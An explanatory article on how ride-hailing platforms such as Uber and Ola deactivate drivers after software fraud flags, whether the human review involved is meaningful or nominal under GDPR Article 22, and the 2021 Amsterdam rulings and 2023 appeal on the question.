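# Nominal human review of automated worker deactivations on platforms

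## How platforms close accounts and when a human decision counts

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms match drivers and couriers with customers through an app. The jobs appear only in the app, so a worker whose account stops working immediately stops earning from that platform. *Deactivation* means that the platform closes a worker's account, permanently unless it describes the closure as temporary. A *temporary suspension* blocks the account for a fixed time or while the platform checks a suspicion.

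Many of these blocks begin with a *flag*, a software signal that a worker may have broken a rule, such as a fraud alert or a selfie that does not match the profile photo. Platforms often tell critics that *reviewers* (staff or contractors) look at the flagged cases. Campaigners and journalists who doubt that the reviewers exercise any real judgment call the practice "robo-firing".

*Meaningful human intervention* is review by a person who has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result from the software. In *nominal review*, also called rubber-stamping, a person formally approves the outcome but does not assess the case or could not realistically change the outcome. The distinction matters in Europe because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law since 2018, restricts *solely automated* decisions that seriously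 affect someone. A decision without meaningful human intervention counts as solely automated.

### One flagged driver, step by step

Uber has published enough about how it deactivates accounts to follow an imaginary driver through the process. The rules differ between countries and change over time, so this example combines several versions.

Uber collects data on drivers long before it suspects them of anything. Its privacy notice for drivers (Uber, 2026) lists location (collected even while the app runs in the background), acceptance and cancellation rates, ratings, identity documents, selfies, customer complaints, and phone readings of harsh braking and speeding. People at the company have chosen what to record, and that limits what a reviewer can see later. For example, a reviewer who sees only a cancellation rate can't tell why the driver cancelled each trip.

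The software then flags the account for suspected fraud, for example when it finds no match between the profile photo and a selfie the driver takes at the start of a shift. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a presentation to officials in Minnesota, also listed account sharing, attempts to trick the identity check, and several devices online at once under one account as signals of fraud. (A driver who has just changed phones might conceivably trigger the last of these.) A person could set the threshold for a flag or test a sample of flags for errors. But by the time a reviewer sees a case, the software has already selected the driver, and the case is labelled as probable fraud.

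The platform may block the account at this point. Under the process Uber described in Minnesota, a driver can lose access during an investigation, which ends in either reinstatement or permanent deactivation. There is a decent argument for acting quickly, because if a stranger is using the account, every further trip puts a passenger in that stranger's car. A person could still compare the two photographs of a face first, which need not take long. If the software blocks the account on its own, the driver loses income before anyone at the company knows about the case, and reinstatement three days later does not restore the lost fares.

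The case now waits in a queue. Managers make most of the human decisions at this stage, out of the driver's sight. They decide how many cases a reviewer must clear in a shift, what evidence appears on the screen, and whether the reviewer may contact the driver. To take an invented example, a reviewer who gets ninety seconds and a match score has very little left to decide.

A reviewer who opens a case can reject the flag, confirm it or ask for more evidence. Uber's promises about this step vary. On its Portugal page, *Understanding why drivers and delivery partners can lose access to their accounts*, Uber writes that "there will always be a manual human review". In its *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2025), it writes that manual reviews "will always play a role", a weaker promise that a platform could keep by involving a human only on appeal.

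The driver then gets a message. In the United States, according to Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026), it contains the reason, any available record of earlier contact with support, an outline of the review process, a button to request a review and a way to upload evidence. A person at the platform could use this message to explain which evidence counted and why. If it gives only a category such as unsafe driving, the driver has to guess what to rebut.

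The last stage is the appeal. Uber promises in its American post that "a real person" evaluates every one. Its Portuguese page is narrower. Drivers there can ask for a review of a decision that removes access for more than seven days and that they cannot fix themselves, "outside of the most serious cases". Uber therefore promises no review of a six-day suspension beyond a message to customer support, and it may not review the most serious accusations either. The reviewer can reverse the decision, but by then the driver has lost income and another employee may have already approved the decision, so in practice the driver has to disprove the accusation.

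In the same American post, Uber says it now shows drivers certain reports in the app and lets them answer before any deactivation. For those reports, a reviewer can weigh the driver's answer as well as the complaint.

### Four arrangements

The important factors are when a person gets involved relative to the block and what that person does. There are four arrangements to distinguish.

In some cases, software both raises the flag and closes the account, with no human involved. The Dutch data protection authority found this at Uber for the years 2018 to 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the system temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. CNIL, the French regulator, described a "complete absence of human intervention"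 in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed.

When a human reviews the case before the block, the software only recommends closing the account, and the driver keeps working unless the reviewer agrees. This takes the platform time and leaves a dangerous driver on the road for longer.

Sometimes the software closes the account and a person reviews the decision only afterwards, either routinely or because the driver complains. Even an excellent review may come too late for the driver to earn that week's rent.

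Review is nominal when a human approves a deactivation without assessing it, whether before or after the account is blocked. The reviewer may be careless or overloaded, or may lack the evidence or authority to disagree.

One company can use several of these at once. For example, it might suspend an account automatically for suspected fraud but have a person review the case before closing the account permanently. The claim that "humans review our decisions" is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing which decisions they review and when.

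Nominal review is the hardest of the four to detect from outside because it leaves almost the same traces as careful review. Both produce an employee's name, a time, an approval and a message to the driver about a completed review. When no human takes part, by contrast, an investigator with access to the system can find blocks that follow flags within seconds and have no employee attached. Timestamps also show whether a review came after the block.

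The *override rate*, the share of flagged cases in which the reviewer rejects what the software indicated, does not by itself show how carefully reviewers check the software. If 30 of 1,000 flags are wrong, a careful reviewer with good evidence rejects those 30, an override rate of 3%. A reviewer who clicks "confirm" every time has a rate of zero, but so does a careful reviewer whose screen shows nothing that would reveal the errors. A rate of 1% could come from careful review of flags that are 99% accurate, or from near-total deference to flags that are wrong one time in ten. To tell these apart, someone has to find out independently how many of the flags were wrong.

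Asking the reviewers may not settle it either, because people are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence points against it. A reviewer who deferred to the software every time can still sincerely report having considered each case.

### What Article 22 restricts

The main European rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that the right applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a "similarly significant" way. The court also read the right as a prohibition in principle, so it binds the platform even if a driver does not invoke it. Article 22 no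 longer applies in Britain, where Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have replaced it, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, then the advisory body of the EU's data protection regulators, gave the most detailed official reading of these terms in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). Under the guidelines, legal effects include the cancellation of a contract. An effect is similarly significant if it is about as serious as a legal effect, for instance because it lastingly changes someone's circumstances or denies them a chance to work.

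Permanent deactivation seems to meet this test easily. Temporary suspension is more arguable, since a one-hour block is neither lasting nor ruinous. The Dutch authority still counted Uber's temporary blocks as significant because, as the CNIL explains, a driver with a blocked account cannot provide rides or earn revenue. On that reasoning, even a short block could qualify, though the courts would probably draw a line somewhere.

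Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, which, read literally, would let a platform avoid it by having any employee open the file. The Working Party tried to close that gap by saying that a company cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's results without any actual influence on the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated. It does not if the software in effect produces a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account. Oversight must be more than "just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

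That guidance is sensible but rather thin. Before it was finalised, the campaign group Privacy International (2017) gave the example of American judges who receive a software score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The judge formally decides, but the score can determine the outcome, especially if nobody has warned the judge about its errors. The group agreed that fabricated involvement should not count and asked for a fuller explanation of what does. The final version sets no minimum time per case or expected override rate, and it gives no method for checking whether a reviewer influenced the decision. The Dutch regulator has since written more detailed criteria.

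### When automation is allowed, and what the driver gets in return

A solely automated decision can still be lawful, under one of three exceptions.

The first exception applies when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. A platform with millions of trips might argue that it cannot operate without automated decisions, and the Working Party accepts that volume can make routine human involvement impractical, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. But the company must show that the automated decision is necessary, and it cannot do so if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A platform that advertises human review of every deactivation has more or less conceded that such a method exists.

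The second exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided that the law also protects the people concerned. The GDPR's preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion, but a platform that wants to prevent fraud can use this exception only if such a law permits the practice.

The third is explicit consent. Drivers could give it by ticking a box, but it is doubtful that they would be choosing freely when the alternative is no work.

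Article 22(4) further restricts automated decisions that rely on face checks. It bars automated decisions based on sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies a person, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require suitable safeguards.

When a platform relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it, at a minimum, to let the driver obtain human intervention from the company, express a point of view, and contest the decision. The Working Party expects a thorough assessment at this stage too, including of anything the driver has added. When the platform instead relies on a law that authorises the automated decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

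The GDPR treats human involvement differently depending on when it happens. A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person really makes it before the block. Having a person hear the complaint afterwards is a safeguard, owed because the decision was automated, and does not make the original block any less automatic. Public arguments tend to blur this distinction. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, its deputy chair Monique Verdier said that a human should "first" have reviewed the decisions, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber answered that its policies include human reviews and a way to dispute suspensions, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A way to dispute a suspension is a safeguard, and offering one does not show whether anyone reviewed the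 case before the suspension began.

Article 15(1)(h) also gives drivers the right to ask whether automated decision-making took place and, if it did, to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about its consequences. The company does not have to disclose its code. In draft guidelines of April 2026, the Dutch authority interpreted "logic" mainly as the relationship between the data and the decision, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). On request, a person should learn which of their data the system used, how heavily it weighted them, and what intermediate scores it produced. A company can limit the explanation to protect trade secrets, but it cannot refuse to give one on those grounds.

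For the driver with the failed selfie, that could mean learning the match score, the threshold and whether a second signal, such as a new phone, was decisive. With these details, the driver can make a specific appeal.

### A score that decides in advance: the SCHUFA ruling

The guidelines focus on what the human does, whereas in December 2023 the CJEU considered how much the outcome depends on the machine.

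The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

The court disagreed and gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include calculating a score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and according to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". When a third party "draws strongly" on such a score to start, carry out or end a contract with someone, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 and is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

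The court was mainly worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation. The bank would have to give her one but generally could not, because it did not know how the score worked. Splitting the process between two companies would let both avoid the rule.

The ruling does not carry straight over to platforms, because it concerned three parties and the court tied its reasoning to that situation. A platform holds both the flag and the final decision, so the same gap in information does not arise. The court's concern about circumvention is still relevant, since a platform can split a decision between software and an employee as easily as two companies can split it between them. If the flag is treated like the score and the reviewer like the bank, the flag may count as the decision when reviewers confirm it in almost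 all cases. However, the court set no threshold for "strongly". It relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

A reviewer may agree with a score most of the time because they defer to it, or because the score is usually right. This distinction did not matter in *OQ v Land Hessen*, the SCHUFA case, because the court asked only how far the outcome followed the score. If the same approach applied to platforms, Article 22 could cover decisions by even a diligent reviewer, provided the flags were accurate enough. Drivers would then not have to prove what a reviewer was thinking, which is practically impossible, but this result is hard to reconcile with guidance that Article 22 does not apply when human review is meaningful. The judgment does not settle which approach applies when the reviewer works for the same company that produces the flags.

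### What a platform gains by naming a reviewer

If a platform can show that a person made the decision, the prohibition in Article 22 does not apply, so the platform needs no exception and does not have to provide the safeguards of Article 22(3). It still has other duties, including processing personal data fairly and giving workers access to their own data. The worker's right to learn the logic behind the decision becomes much weaker, because Article 15(1)(h) guarantees it "at least" for decisions under Article 22 and leaves other cases uncertain.

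Genuine review requires trained people, time, and a willingness to let some flagged drivers keep working. Nominal review takes a few seconds of someone's attention and receives the same legal treatment unless a court or regulator examines how the decision was made. This gives platforms an incentive to choose nominal review, but it does not prove that any given platform has done so. Platforms also lose money when they remove good drivers, which is a reason to want reviewers who catch mistakes.

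When a British drivers' union took Uber to court in the Netherlands, the company told the BBC that it deactivated accounts only after manual review by a specialist team, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's account of its risk team, which the drivers had not contested, and therefore refused to give them access to the logic behind the fraud signals. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes the case as clear-cut on those facts, but adds that it remains debatable how far Article 22 covers decisions that are largely rather than solely automated.

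Knowing what the flag was based on and what the reviewer saw would help a driver show that the reviewer merely confirmed the flag. But the company can withhold much of this information by saying that a reviewer made the decision, which is the claim the driver is disputing.

Under the GDPR's accountability principle, in Article 5(2), a company must be able to demonstrate that it complies. The Working Party wants companies to record how far humans are involved in a decision and at what stage. Such a record would show whether a process had no human reviewer. To reveal nominal review, it would also have to show what evidence the reviewer had, how long the case took and what happened when a reviewer disagreed with the software.

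## The 2021 Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

In early 2021 the Amsterdam District Court gave four judgments about the software that ride-hailing platforms use to manage their drivers. Three concerned Uber and one concerned Ola, whose parent company is based in India. On 24 February the court held that Uber had deactivated six drivers by solely automated decisions. On 11 March it held that people at Uber had decided to deactivate four others. The court did not examine the work of Uber's reviewers in either case.

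### Why British drivers sued in Amsterdam

The drivers had the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain the data platforms hold about them. James Farrar, a former Uber driver, directed Worker Info Exchange, and Yaseen Aslam was the union's president. In February 2021 Farrar and Aslam won a case at the UK Supreme Court, which held that Uber's drivers are workers entitled to the minimum wage and holiday pay.

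That ruling made data more valuable to drivers. To claim the minimum wage for every hour logged on, they need a record of those hours, which the platform holds. The Ola drivers gave this as one reason for suing, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021). They also wanted to know how far algorithms managed their work, because management control helps prove an employment relationship. Worker Info Exchange planned to pool drivers' data in a trust and use it in collective bargaining.

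Uber and Ola both controlled their drivers' data from the Netherlands, as ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* explains. The UK Supreme Court had found an employment relationship between drivers and Uber's London company, but the Dutch company Uber B.V. owned the app. The GDPR lets people sue a company in the country where it is established. Uber argued that drivers from Britain and Portugal could not bring their complaints to Amsterdam, but the court rejected this argument.

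The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, had earlier won a case against the Dutch government over a system that profiled residents of particular neighbourhoods for risk. Farrar then called him to ask whether British drivers could simply request their data in the Netherlands. In Brave New Europe's 2022 interview *The legal battle for Uber drivers’ data rights*, Ekker said most of the litigation was still "nothing more than subject access requests" and had grown only because the companies resisted so hard.

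Three British drivers and one Portuguese driver filed the deactivation case on 26 October 2020, according to The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020). They sought more than data, arguing that European law required a human to intervene before Uber made a decision as important as deactivation. The case took until March 2021, by which time the same court had already decided a separate claim by six other drivers.

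### The default judgment of 24 February

Five of the six drivers were British and one was Dutch, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*. Uber had accused them of fraud. One of them, Abdifatah Abdalla, a London driver, said that after the app detected two sign-in attempts from different locations, Uber accused him of sharing his account and gave him no evidence. Such attempts are a reasonable ground for suspicion, but they do not show who made them, and a reviewer would probably have had to ask the driver to find out.

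A month after Abdalla lost his Uber account, Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's private hire drivers, revoked his licence. This also barred him from working for rival apps such as Bolt and Kapten.

Uber did not appear in the Amsterdam case, so the court gave judgment by default. In default cases, a Dutch court normally grants the claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded. The court held that the deactivations were decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). It annulled them and ordered Uber to restore the accounts within a week. Uber would owe €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €50,000.

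Reports differ on how much money the court awarded. The UK Human Rights Blog mentions only €3,536.89, which it describes as costs. Computer Weekly puts the drivers' combined compensation at just under €99,000. Together these come to a little over €102,000, which fits the "over €100,000" in Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing*. ITV's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) gives a higher figure of €150,000. This may come from adding the maximum penalty to the compensation, which gives almost exactly that amount.

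Sources also disagree about who the drivers in the default judgment were. The UK Human Rights Blog describes three claimants from Britain and one from Lisbon, but those were the four drivers in the March case. Ekker also recalled four drivers a year after the default judgment. The union that brought the claim and the press both counted six at the time.

Uber and the six drivers, who had complained that their deactivations were automatic and not properly considered, disagree about why the company was absent. Uber said it learned of the case only in April, when the union began briefing journalists, and blamed the union's lawyers for not following proper procedure. It called the judgment "automatic and not considered". Ekker replied that he had warned the company before suing, and that bailiffs had served both the summons and the judgment at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters.

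These accounts mostly concern different documents. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber respond to ADCU Dutch court ruling* (2021), Uber planned to argue that nobody had handed the judgment to a member of Uber B.V.'s board in person, which Dutch law requires for default rulings. That argument helps Uber show that it could still contest the judgment in April, but it does not explain Uber's absence in February, since the judgment did not exist until then. To explain that absence, Uber would need to address the summons, including Ekker's specific claim that a bailiff delivered it to the headquarters.

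Uber said it first learned of the ruling on 8 April and would apply within four weeks of that date to have the judgment set aside. In mid-April the union ADCU complained in *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers* that Uber had neither restored the accounts nor paid, although the deadline had passed. How the application ended is unclear. Ekker said in 2022 that the court had overruled the automated decisions and that the drivers had received around €100,000. This suggests that the judgment survived, or at least that Uber paid, but Ekker represented the drivers and did not mention Uber's application.

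The union described the judgment as the first in which a court had overturned an automated decision to dismiss workers. That may well be an accurate description of the order, but the judgment is weak evidence about Uber's review process because the court heard only the drivers' side.

A London court looked more closely at the facts of one deactivation. On 12 April the City of London Magistrates' Court ordered TfL to give Abdalla his licence back. It concluded that "no investigation has taken place" and criticised TfL's "willingness to accept" Uber's evidence. TfL responded that it always requires the evidence behind a company's decision to dismiss a driver and reviews it with other relevant information before revoking a licence. If the magistrates were right, TfL did what critics accuse platform reviewers of doing, which is to treat an accuser's conclusion as reliable and add a formal decision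 to it. Because TfL officials handled Abdalla's case as well as whoever dealt with it at Uber, someone counting the people involved could easily have overestimated how often anyone had checked the original suspicion.

### Uber's risk team and the ruling of 11 March

In the case that Uber did defend, it had accused the four drivers of more elaborate schemes. According to van Helden (2021), in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, Uber alleged that some drivers had posed as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees from it, and that others had manipulated the driver app to identify the more expensive rides before accepting one. The drivers denied the accusations and argued that software had made the decisions and that Uber had not given them the information it owed them.

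Uber replied that employees made these decisions. It described the process to the court roughly as follows.

1. Software detects activity that might be fraudulent and raises a flag.
2. The case goes to the EMEA Operational Risk team, a specialised group of employees. (EMEA stands for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.)
3. An employee investigates the flag and the "facts and circumstances" under internal protocols, also drawing on the team's knowledge and experience, to confirm fraud or rule it out.
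4. If there is a consistent pattern of fraud, Uber deactivates the account only when two employees agree. If they disagree, a third investigates.

The fullest English account of this evidence, on DP Tribune, adds that Uber also explained each of the four deactivations. One driver had allegedly used software that revealed a passenger's destination before the driver accepted the trip. Uber said that it had warned the driver that a repeat would end the account, found the software in use again a few days later, investigated again, and then closed the account. (The events dated from 2018. Uber later began to show drivers the destination before they accept, so the information that the driver had allegedly obtained by cheating is now part of the service.)

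This process appears good, with human involvement before the block, a second opinion, and in at least one case a warning, but most of these features are also compatible with nominal review. Software alone could have warned that driver after the first detection and closed the account after the second. An internal protocol could require a reviewer to look for innocent explanations, or it could be a checklist that ends in "confirm" whenever the software has found enough suspicious trips.

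The value of the two-person rule also depends on how disagreements are settled and whether the reviewers work independently. Suppose, hypothetically, that one reviewer alone notices 30% of mistaken flags, so 70% of wrongly flagged drivers lose their accounts. If two such reviewers work independently and any disagreement saves the driver, the figure falls to 49%. But if a third reviewer settles disagreements, it rises to about 78%, because the driver now needs two of the three to notice the mistake. With reviewers who notice 80% of mistaken flags, the same three-person arrangement cuts wrongful deactivations from 20% to about 10%. This version of the rule therefore improves on a single reviewer only if reviewers already notice most mistaken flags. If the second employee can see the first one's conclusion and tends to go along with it, a second review adds very little in either case.

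To judge the rule, the court would have needed to know whether the second employee saw the first one's conclusion, how long the second employee spent on a case, how often the two disagreed, and what the third employee's investigation involved. It did not have to ask because, as Gellert and colleagues explain, Dutch civil courts treat one party's statement as proven if the other party does not contest it. Uber had described its process, and the court found that the drivers had not disputed the description. It said that "in the absence of evidence to the contrary" it would assume that Uber's explanation was correct. It therefore concluded that there had been meaningful human intervention, that the deactivations were not solely automated, and that the drivers thus had no right to learn the logic behind the flags.

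Uber then announced that the court had "confirmed that Uber's processes have meaningful human involvement". This accurately describes the legal conclusion, but it suggests that the court had investigated those processes. The ruling established that Article 22 did not apply if Uber's process worked as Uber described it.

It's somewhat puzzling that the drivers didn't dispute Uber's description, since their whole claim was that no human had really decided. This was probably partly because they knew nothing about how the risk team worked. They did have some indirect evidence. Ekker later said that all of them had received very standard messages with very vague explanations, as one would expect if nobody had looked at the individual case. This isn't strong evidence, because a careful reviewer might also send a standard message, for instance to avoid telling fraudsters how the company had caught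 them.

ADCU blamed the court for the gap. It argued that the judges had "unduly put the burden of proof on workers", who had to show that a decision was automated before they could demand an explanation. The complaint has force, because only Uber has most of the information a driver would need to dispute its description. In the court's defence, a driver can contest a statement without being able to disprove it, and a civil judge who investigates undisputed facts is in effect arguing one side's case. The drivers could have denied that the reviews were meaningful and asked the court to make Uber substantiate its account, which is roughly what they did on appeal.

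### What Uber still had to disclose

Two of the four drivers won part of their case. The court found that Uber had never made clear which specific fraudulent acts had led to their deactivation. They could not check which personal data Uber had used, so the decision was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court gave Uber two months to let them see the personal data behind the decision, in a form that let them verify that Uber had processed it correctly and lawfully.

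This order rested on the general right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, which applies whether or not a human made the decision. Uber had objected that more disclosure would show drivers how its fraud detection worked and help them get around it. The concern was plausible, since a fraudster who learns which pattern of trips was flagged can avoid it, but the court held that in these two cases it could not outweigh the drivers' right to their data. The court refused compensation, including to these two drivers, because they had not shown harm to their person or reputation. It also set no penalty for delay, because it trusted Uber to comply voluntarily.

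The court accepted that Uber employees had studied the facts and circumstances of each case, yet in half the cases Uber had not told the driver what those facts were. These findings are in some tension, but both can be true, since a company can investigate a case thoroughly without explaining it well to the driver. However, an investigation in which the driver does not know the accusation is likely to miss innocent explanations that only the driver could supply. Two reviewers who agree after reading the same trip data may both have missed the same explanation.

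The personal data might have helped the two drivers dispute Uber's account of its investigation, but they would receive the data only after the court had relied on that account.

### Ola's deductions and scores

Three British drivers brought the Ola case. They had asked Ola for their data in June and August 2020 and considered the reply incomplete. Ola argued that the drivers were abusing their right of access by using it to gather evidence about their employment status. The court ruled that people need not give a reason for requesting their data, and that wanting to check its accuracy and lawfulness was enough in any case.

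Under Article 22, the main question was which of Ola's automated systems made decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The court assessed each system separately.

| Ola's system | What it did | Solely automated decision under Article 22? | What Ola had to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud probability score | Predicted a driver's behaviour and reliability | No | The personal data behind the risk profile |
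| Earnings profile | Classified drivers by earnings, with an influence on the work they received | No | The personal data behind the profile |
| Guardian | Monitored trips for irregularities | No | The personal data it used |
| Trip allocation | Matched drivers with passengers | No | Nothing further |
| Penalties and deductions | Took money from a driver when it judged a trip invalid | Yes | The personal data, plus the main criteria and their role |

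The deductions met every condition. The software decided that a trip was invalid and imposed the penalty, and Ola's own explanation of the process showed that no person intervened first. Gellert and colleagues report that the court found the effect significant because a penalty changed the driver's rights under the agreement with Ola. It was enough that the software took away part of a fare the contract entitled the driver to, even if the loss was small.

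Ola could therefore make such deductions by software alone only if it had a legal ground, such as necessity for the contract. The court also required Ola to tell drivers "the main assessment criteria and their role in the automated decision", so that they could understand the decision and check whether the processing was correct and lawful. Suppose, for example, that the software cancels a fare when a trip lasts under two minutes and the car's route does not match the passenger's. Ola would have to name both criteria and explain how each counted. A driver could then answer that the passenger had got out early.

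Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a court in Europe had recognised a right to such an explanation under the GDPR. They added that Ola would probably have to set up a way for drivers to have a person reconsider a deduction. The drivers had sued for information, which the court ordered Ola to provide, but it did not order Ola to stop the deductions.

The court treated the other systems differently because the drivers had not proved a significant effect. It accepted that these systems had some influence and classed the scoring as *profiling*, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or performance at work. That entitled the drivers to see the data used in their profiles and the segments Ola had sorted them into, so that they could check for mistakes, but not to learn how Ola weighed the data or what a given score led to.

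So a driver who lost a small part of one fare had stronger rights than a driver whom the software had marked as a probable fraudster. This odd result follows from how the court put the question. A driver can point to the money missing after a deduction, whereas the effect of a score is hard to see. ADCU says that Ola used the fraud score and the earnings profile in automated decisions about who gets work, but a driver cannot easily identify trips that the app never offered. The drivers had gone to court partly to find out how Ola used the scores, and they needed that information to prove the effect.

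In 2021 the Amsterdam court looked for an effect that Ola's drivers could show, and found one only for the deductions. The result might be different today, because since the 2023 SCHUFA ruling a lawyer for the drivers could argue that the fraud score is itself the decision whenever reviewers nearly always follow it.

Observers disagreed about who had won. The union called the day a historic victory. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, titled its entry on the Ola judgment *Ola does not need to provide further information or data to drivers*, even though the entry lists ratings and profile data that Ola did have to hand over. The union was closer to right on the law, since the requirement to explain the deductions was new. However, the court refused a large share of the data that the drivers had requested.

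### The parallel ruling on Uber's data

The third ruling of 11 March concerned Uber drivers who wanted access to their data more generally. Much of it dealt with how Uber assigns trips. The company groups nearby drivers and passengers into a batch and looks for the best matches, using factors such as location, direction of travel and traffic. It also avoids pairing drivers with passengers who once gave them one star. The court accepted that this matching system has some influence on drivers, but found no legal or similarly significant effect. It reached the same conclusion about upfront pricing.

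These drivers, who had no deactivation to challenge, also argued that Uber had not demonstrated any meaningful human intervention in its anti-fraud processes. The court found that the drivers in the deactivation case had not raised this argument. Here the argument failed because the drivers had not explained that Uber had concluded they were guilty of fraud, a difference between the cases that the court itself pointed out.

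The court ordered Uber to give drivers their passenger ratings for individual trips, with the passengers' identities hidden. Until then, drivers could see only an average over their last 500 trips. The court refused them access to manual notes, tags and reports about them. Such notes are one of the few places where Uber's staff might record their reasoning, so without them it is harder to tell whether staff exercise judgment. When the drivers appealed, ADCU said that Worker Info Exchange had found evidence of performance-related tags on driver profiles, such as "negative attitude". If so, staff were forming opinions about drivers, but the tags alone do not show whether those opinions influenced deactivations.

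### Why one court reached opposite results

The February and March judgments on Uber differ mainly in which side's account went unopposed, and each time the court accepted that account. In February, the drivers said that software had deactivated them, and Uber did not appear in court to deny it. In March, Uber said that its risk team had made the decisions, and the court found that the drivers had not denied this. If Uber had appeared in February and described the same two-person rule, it might well have won, unless those drivers had contested the description. In the Ola ruling, the court likewise took Ola's description of its deductions at face value, and that description included no human involvement.

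Both Uber rulings may have been factually correct. Ekker said the February case was about identity checks by facial recognition, and Abdalla's deactivation began with sign-ins from two locations. The March case involved allegations of invented cancellations and manipulated apps. Uber could have sent such allegations to its risk team while leaving identity and sign-in checks largely to software. Uber did not defend the February deactivations on this basis. It said the two cases raised similar issues and that it had won the one in which it was heard.

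If a company's uncontested description of its process is enough, that description can determine whether Article 22 applies. This is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's accountability principle, which the court could have read as requiring Uber to produce case files, or at least figures on how often its employees rejected a flag. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* (2023), a book chapter on these judgments, criticises several of the court's views and argues that courts are indispensable to removing procedural barriers for workers who use their data rights.

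The four deactivated drivers appealed, this time arguing expressly that Uber's decisions had lacked meaningful human intervention. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result in April 2023. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court found that the reviews were only symbolic.

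## The 2023 appeal that called Uber's review symbolic

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of four drivers whose deactivations, according to the district court in 2021, had been decided by Uber's staff. Uber again described a specialised team that investigated fraud flags, but this time the drivers disputed the description. The court held that three of the four decisions had been solely automated because Uber had failed to show that the reviewers did anything significant. This is a weaker conclusion than finding that the reviewers rubber-stamped the flags.

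### Uber's account of the decisions

*Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, gives the fullest English account of the reasoning. Each driver had received a message saying that Uber had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done.

According to Uber, the process began with a program called ERAF, which uses dozens of rules to detect various kinds of fraud. A rule might flag a driver who cancels many rides within a short time, which can be a way to collect cancellation fees. As in 2021, Uber said two members of its operational risk team then investigated the flag under internal protocols and made the final decision.

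*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes how the court compared this account with Uber's own documents. Uber's privacy notice from the period listed the deactivation of users identified as fraudsters as an example of automated decision-making. This is awkward for Uber's argument that people make these decisions, though the company could reply that it used the term loosely, for any decision in which software plays a part. The court also observed that the deactivation messages were very general and mentioned no concrete conduct.

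The court readily found that the other conditions of Article 22 were met. Ending Uber's agreement with each driver had a legal effect, and losing access to work through the app affected the drivers significantly. The court also classed the fraud detection as profiling, because the software evaluated drivers' reliability and behaviour, and Uber had not sufficiently disputed this. The outcome therefore depended on what the two employees had contributed.

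### What the court found missing

Uber said that one or more members of its risk team in Kraków, Poland, had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, the court said Uber had in no way shown this work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber had not explained who the reviewers were. The court said their qualifications and level of knowledge were unclear, so there was "insufficient evidence of actual human intervention", as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Competence matters because someone who doesn't understand how the software detects fraud, or how drivers in London work, will struggle to notice when a flag is wrong. But proof of competence would not have been enough to show that the review was meaningful, because a company could still give qualified reviewers too little time,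 such as a minute per case.

There was also no evidence that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side before it closed their accounts. This lack of contact seems to have mattered most, judging by the case of the remaining driver, who lost the appeal. Uber stated that it had held a personal interview with that driver before the deactivation. The driver did not dispute this, and the court considered it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened.

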